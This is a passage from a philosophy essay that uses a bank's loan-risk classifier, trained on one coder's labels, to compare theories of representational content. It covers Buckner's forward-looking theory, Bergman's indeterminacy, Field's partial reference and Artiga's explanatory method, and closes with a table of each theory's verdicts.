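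Another problem is that users can have different purposes. If design and use both determine a system's function, the American hospital system has two functions, predicting cost and identifying need, and a patient's score can be right about one and wrong about the other. That seems fair, but other uses are harder to accept as functions. Suppose a lender buys a list of the bank's high scorers to find people desperate enough to pay 60% interest. If one of them isn't desperate, it would be odd to say the bank's score was false.

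Counting only established uses, as we considered for knowledge maximisation, would exclude a one-off purchase, but it wouldn't settle a conflict between designers and users who both have long-standing policies. The account would need to rank their purposes or accept that one output can have several contents.

On this account, the cancer detector that came to track inflammation has the function of finding inflammation once doctors use it for that, whatever its original training was for. If some doctors still use it to look for cancer, it has both functions.

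### Where further learning would lead

*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) proposes that a representation's content is whatever property error correction would make it better at indicating, "if it is revised at all". When Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a "big kitty". She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so her past responses seem to suggest that her concept covered both. Buckner argues that it was a concept of cats all along, because she would predictably learn to exclude tigers.

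The correction has to come from the learner's own predictions. An animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck may expect quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it has evidence of a mistake without being told that the object is a decoy.

Buckner sets supervised learning aside because someone else has to supply the right answers, which would make the theory circular as an account of how minds first get content. For a loan classifier, we can allow the content to depend on Pat, but then training corrects the classifier toward Pat's labels even when they are wrong. If Pat marks every speculator "high risk", more training moves the classifier closer to "high risk or speculator".

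Suppose instead that the bank retrains the classifier every month on repayment records, which can contradict its predictions without relying on anyone's opinion. The corrections should then push the classifier towards tracking likely default. However, the bank gets records only for people it lends to. It rejected the bridge engineer, and if it rejects every frequent mover, it will never get records showing that some of them are safe. Retraining may therefore never separate "likely to default" from "likely to default or moves often". To separate them, the bank would have to lend to some frequent movers despite their scores.

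Many banks would stop training and leave the parameters fixed. On Buckner's theory, frogs that keep snapping at pellets and can't learn from the experience have no forward-looking content, though they may have a simpler kind. The same is true of a classifier with fixed parameters. The clause "if it is revised at all" covers a learner that happens not to change, but it doesn't cover this classifier, which can no longer learn.

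If we counted the engineers as part of the system because they could restart the training, the scores would lose their content if the bank dismissed them, even though every applicant would still get the same number. Buckner is mainly concerned with animals and with systems that learn from their own prediction errors, so this is not an objection to the theory as applied to those cases. But it does mean that we can't use the theory to determine whether a finished classifier was wrong about the engineer.

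### Accepting several contents

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, suggests that some states have no single content. When a small dark object crosses a frog's field of view, a state in its brain makes the frog shoot out its tongue. Philosophers disagree about whether this state represents a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing, and even about which answer a good theory should give. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the state has all of these contents.

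Disagreement alone is weak evidence for this, since people also disagree about questions that have answers. The argument is stronger because the philosophers could agree on every fact about the frog's brain and history and still disagree about what the state represents. This resembles Quine's argument about translation and is open to a similar reply, that somebody has given the wrong weight to one of those facts.

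Bergman compares the frog's state with a vague word such as "bald". There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but the word stays useful because its possible meanings fall within limits, and none of them covers someone with a full head of hair. A far worse indeterminacy would allow any continuation of past use, as when someone's past additions fit quaddition as well as addition. In the bank's case, if all 1,048,576 ways of grouping 20 new applicants were candidate contents, no verdict on them would be settled. Most verdicts would be settled if the only candidates were "likely to default" and "moves often".

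*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) largely drops the comparison with vagueness. The frog's state definitely meets the conditions for having several contents, but it is unclear whether "at least 180 cm tall", or the same phrase with any other exact height, meets the condition for being the meaning of "tall". A list of precise candidates would also need a sharp cut-off, which "tall" doesn't seem to have. Bergman still defends indeterminacy, but can no longer use vagueness as a precedent. He also recognises that grue-like candidates might get onto the frog's list, and responds by relying on a distinction between natural and grue-like resemblance, which he says many other areas of philosophy also need. For the loan classifier, this response raises the earlier doubts about whether "likely to default" is natural enough.

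### True and false without a single content

Hartry Field had already shown in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) how statements can be true or false when a word has no single referent. Physicists after Einstein distinguish an object's rest mass from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Newton didn't make this distinction, and Field argued that his word "mass" partially referred to both quantities. On Field's account, a statement containing such a word is true if it is true on every interpretation of the word, and false if it is false on every one. Newton's claim that it takes more force to accelerate a body of greater mass is true on both interpretations. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, and "mass doesn't depend on speed" is true only of rest mass, so neither statement is simply true or false. But joining them with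 "and" makes a false statement, because one part is false on each interpretation.

For example, suppose a classifier's output partially refers to both likely default and frequent moves. Suppose also that it gives high scores to all the frequent movers among 1,000 applicants, and to nobody else.

| Applicants | Number | Verdict | If it is about default | If it is about moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
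| Likely to default and move often | 400 | High risk | True | True |
| Neither | 400 | Low risk | True | True |
| Only move often | 100 | High risk | False | True |
| Only likely to default | 100 | Low risk | False | True |

The verdicts on 800 applicants are true, and those on the other 200, including the bridge engineer, are neither true nor false. None is false, because the classifier matches one of the candidates on every applicant. An output is definitely mistaken only if it fits neither candidate. Suppose the network also memorised Pat's wrong label for a retired teacher who has lived in the same house for 30 years. Her high score would be false on both interpretations. Dretske's theory could not establish that the score is false, but this conclusion assumes that "Pat's verdict" isn't a third candidate.

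Bergman's view gives a slightly different account of the engineer's case, in which each content sets its own standard. Her score meets the standard for frequent moves but fails the one for likely default. This gives her a more definite complaint than if her score were neither true nor false. But people usually take truth to be all or nothing, so Bergman has to distinguish a representation's being correct from its being true.

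Using a state in more ways can reduce the number of things it could plausibly refer to. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore small dark objects when it has just heard the pop of a BB gun. If its brain state represented small dark objects, the frog would now be missing some of them, which is a strange description of an animal that has become better at finding food. It is more natural to say that the state represented flies, or edible things, from the start. A bank might likewise use its scores to set interest rates, decide how much money to hold in reserve, and choose which customers to phone about late payments. These uses all depend on how likely people are to default, not on how often they move. If a classifier is used only to reject people, mostly on the basis of one number on a form, there is much less reason to say that it refers to default risk rather than frequency of moving.

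### Choosing the property that explains the others

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, tries to remove the indeterminacy. He thinks common sense and science generally assign single contents to mental states, and that a theory should do so too if it can. He starts with Millikan's approach, which lists properties that helped a state to succeed. He then takes the content to be the property on the list that best explains why the others occur together.

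Artiga's main example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that respond to small moving targets and guide it towards prey. If it ate only mosquitoes, the candidates for what the neurons represent would include being a mosquito, being small, being able to fly and being nutritious. Being a mosquito explains why something is small, winged and nutritious, but being nutritious doesn't explain why it has wings, so the neurons would represent mosquitoes. Similarly, honeybees collect water to cool their nests, and they represent it as water because being water explains why what they collect is liquid, evaporates and cools.

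The method suits many medical classifiers. A tumour explains the shadow on a scan, the patient's weight loss and the abnormal blood test, so a detector that succeeds by responding to these signs would represent tumours. The method also has a clear advantage for the loan classifier. Pat's verdict doesn't explain why an applicant has debts or moves often, so the method would select properties that do explain this over Pat's verdict.

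Artiga's method does not seem to select likely default, the property that the bank wanted to detect, either. Like being nutritious, likely default matters a great deal to whoever uses the signal but explains few of the other candidates. Debts and insecure work explain why someone is likely to default, and insecure work may also explain why they keep moving. If insecure work is on the list of candidates, the method would favour it over likely default.

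There may also be no single best explanation. Real dragonflies eat aphids and leafhoppers as well as mosquitoes, and Artiga accepts that their neurons represent something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", and so on for their other prey. If the list is long enough, he adds, "bug" would be a roughly accurate summary. Borrowers also default for unrelated reasons, as the comparison with gold showed. "High risk" could roughly summarize the properties that lead to default, but it covers more than any list of them, because someone likely to default for a new reason would be high risk without having any of the listed properties.

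Artiga doesn't try to exclude artificial disjunctions such as "mosquito or flying pig", which he regards as a problem for philosophy in general. This is reasonable for dragonflies but less satisfactory for classifiers, because a wrong label can give a disjunction such as "high risk or one of A, B and C" a real role in training.

### Three cases compared

The table shows what a high score would express under each theory in three cases: Pat's wrong labels for A, B and C; coders who mark every speculator "high risk"; and a training set that includes many applicants Pat invented. The entries follow from the theories as described here, and the theories' proponents haven't given all of these verdicts themselves.

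| Theory | Three stray errors | Systematic coder bias | Invented applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-property reading | A property that A, B and C also have | "High risk or speculator", or another property that fits | Possibly a property of forms |
| Coder's-intention reading | High risk | High risk | High risk, even if Pat has never seen a real file |
| Knowledge maximisation | High risk | High risk, if the scores are reliable enough | High risk, if the scores are reliable enough |
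| Function from training alone | Pat's verdict | The coders' verdict | Pat's verdict |
| Deployment function | High risk | High risk | High risk, if the scores carry information about it |
| Forward-looking, still learning | Whatever later corrections lead to | "High risk or speculator" with the same coders, likely default with adequate repayment records | Likely default, if the corrections come from enough real borrowers |
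| Forward-looking, training over | No content of this kind | No content of this kind | No content of this kind |
| Several contents | High risk and Pat's verdict | High risk and the coders' verdict | High risk and Pat's verdict |
| Artiga's method | Probably causes of default | Probably causes of default | Probably causes of default among real borrowers |

"Pat's verdict" can mean what Pat wrote or what Pat would write if Pat read the file now. If Pat marked A "high risk" by ticking the wrong box, A's high score is true on the first meaning and false on the second. Only the second meaning applies to a new applicant, because Pat has written nothing about them. The two meanings give the same result for the prejudiced coders, who would mark safe speculators "high risk" every time.

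The choice of theory also matters more in some cases than in others. If a score expresses both high risk and Pat's verdict, and Pat's only errors are the three in 4,000 files, the two contents differ for only 0.075% of those people. If the coders are prejudiced and one applicant in ten is a safe speculator, the two contents differ for 10%. For the invented applicants, the figure depends on how often Pat's idea of a risky person is wrong about real people, and the invented files provide no evidence about that.
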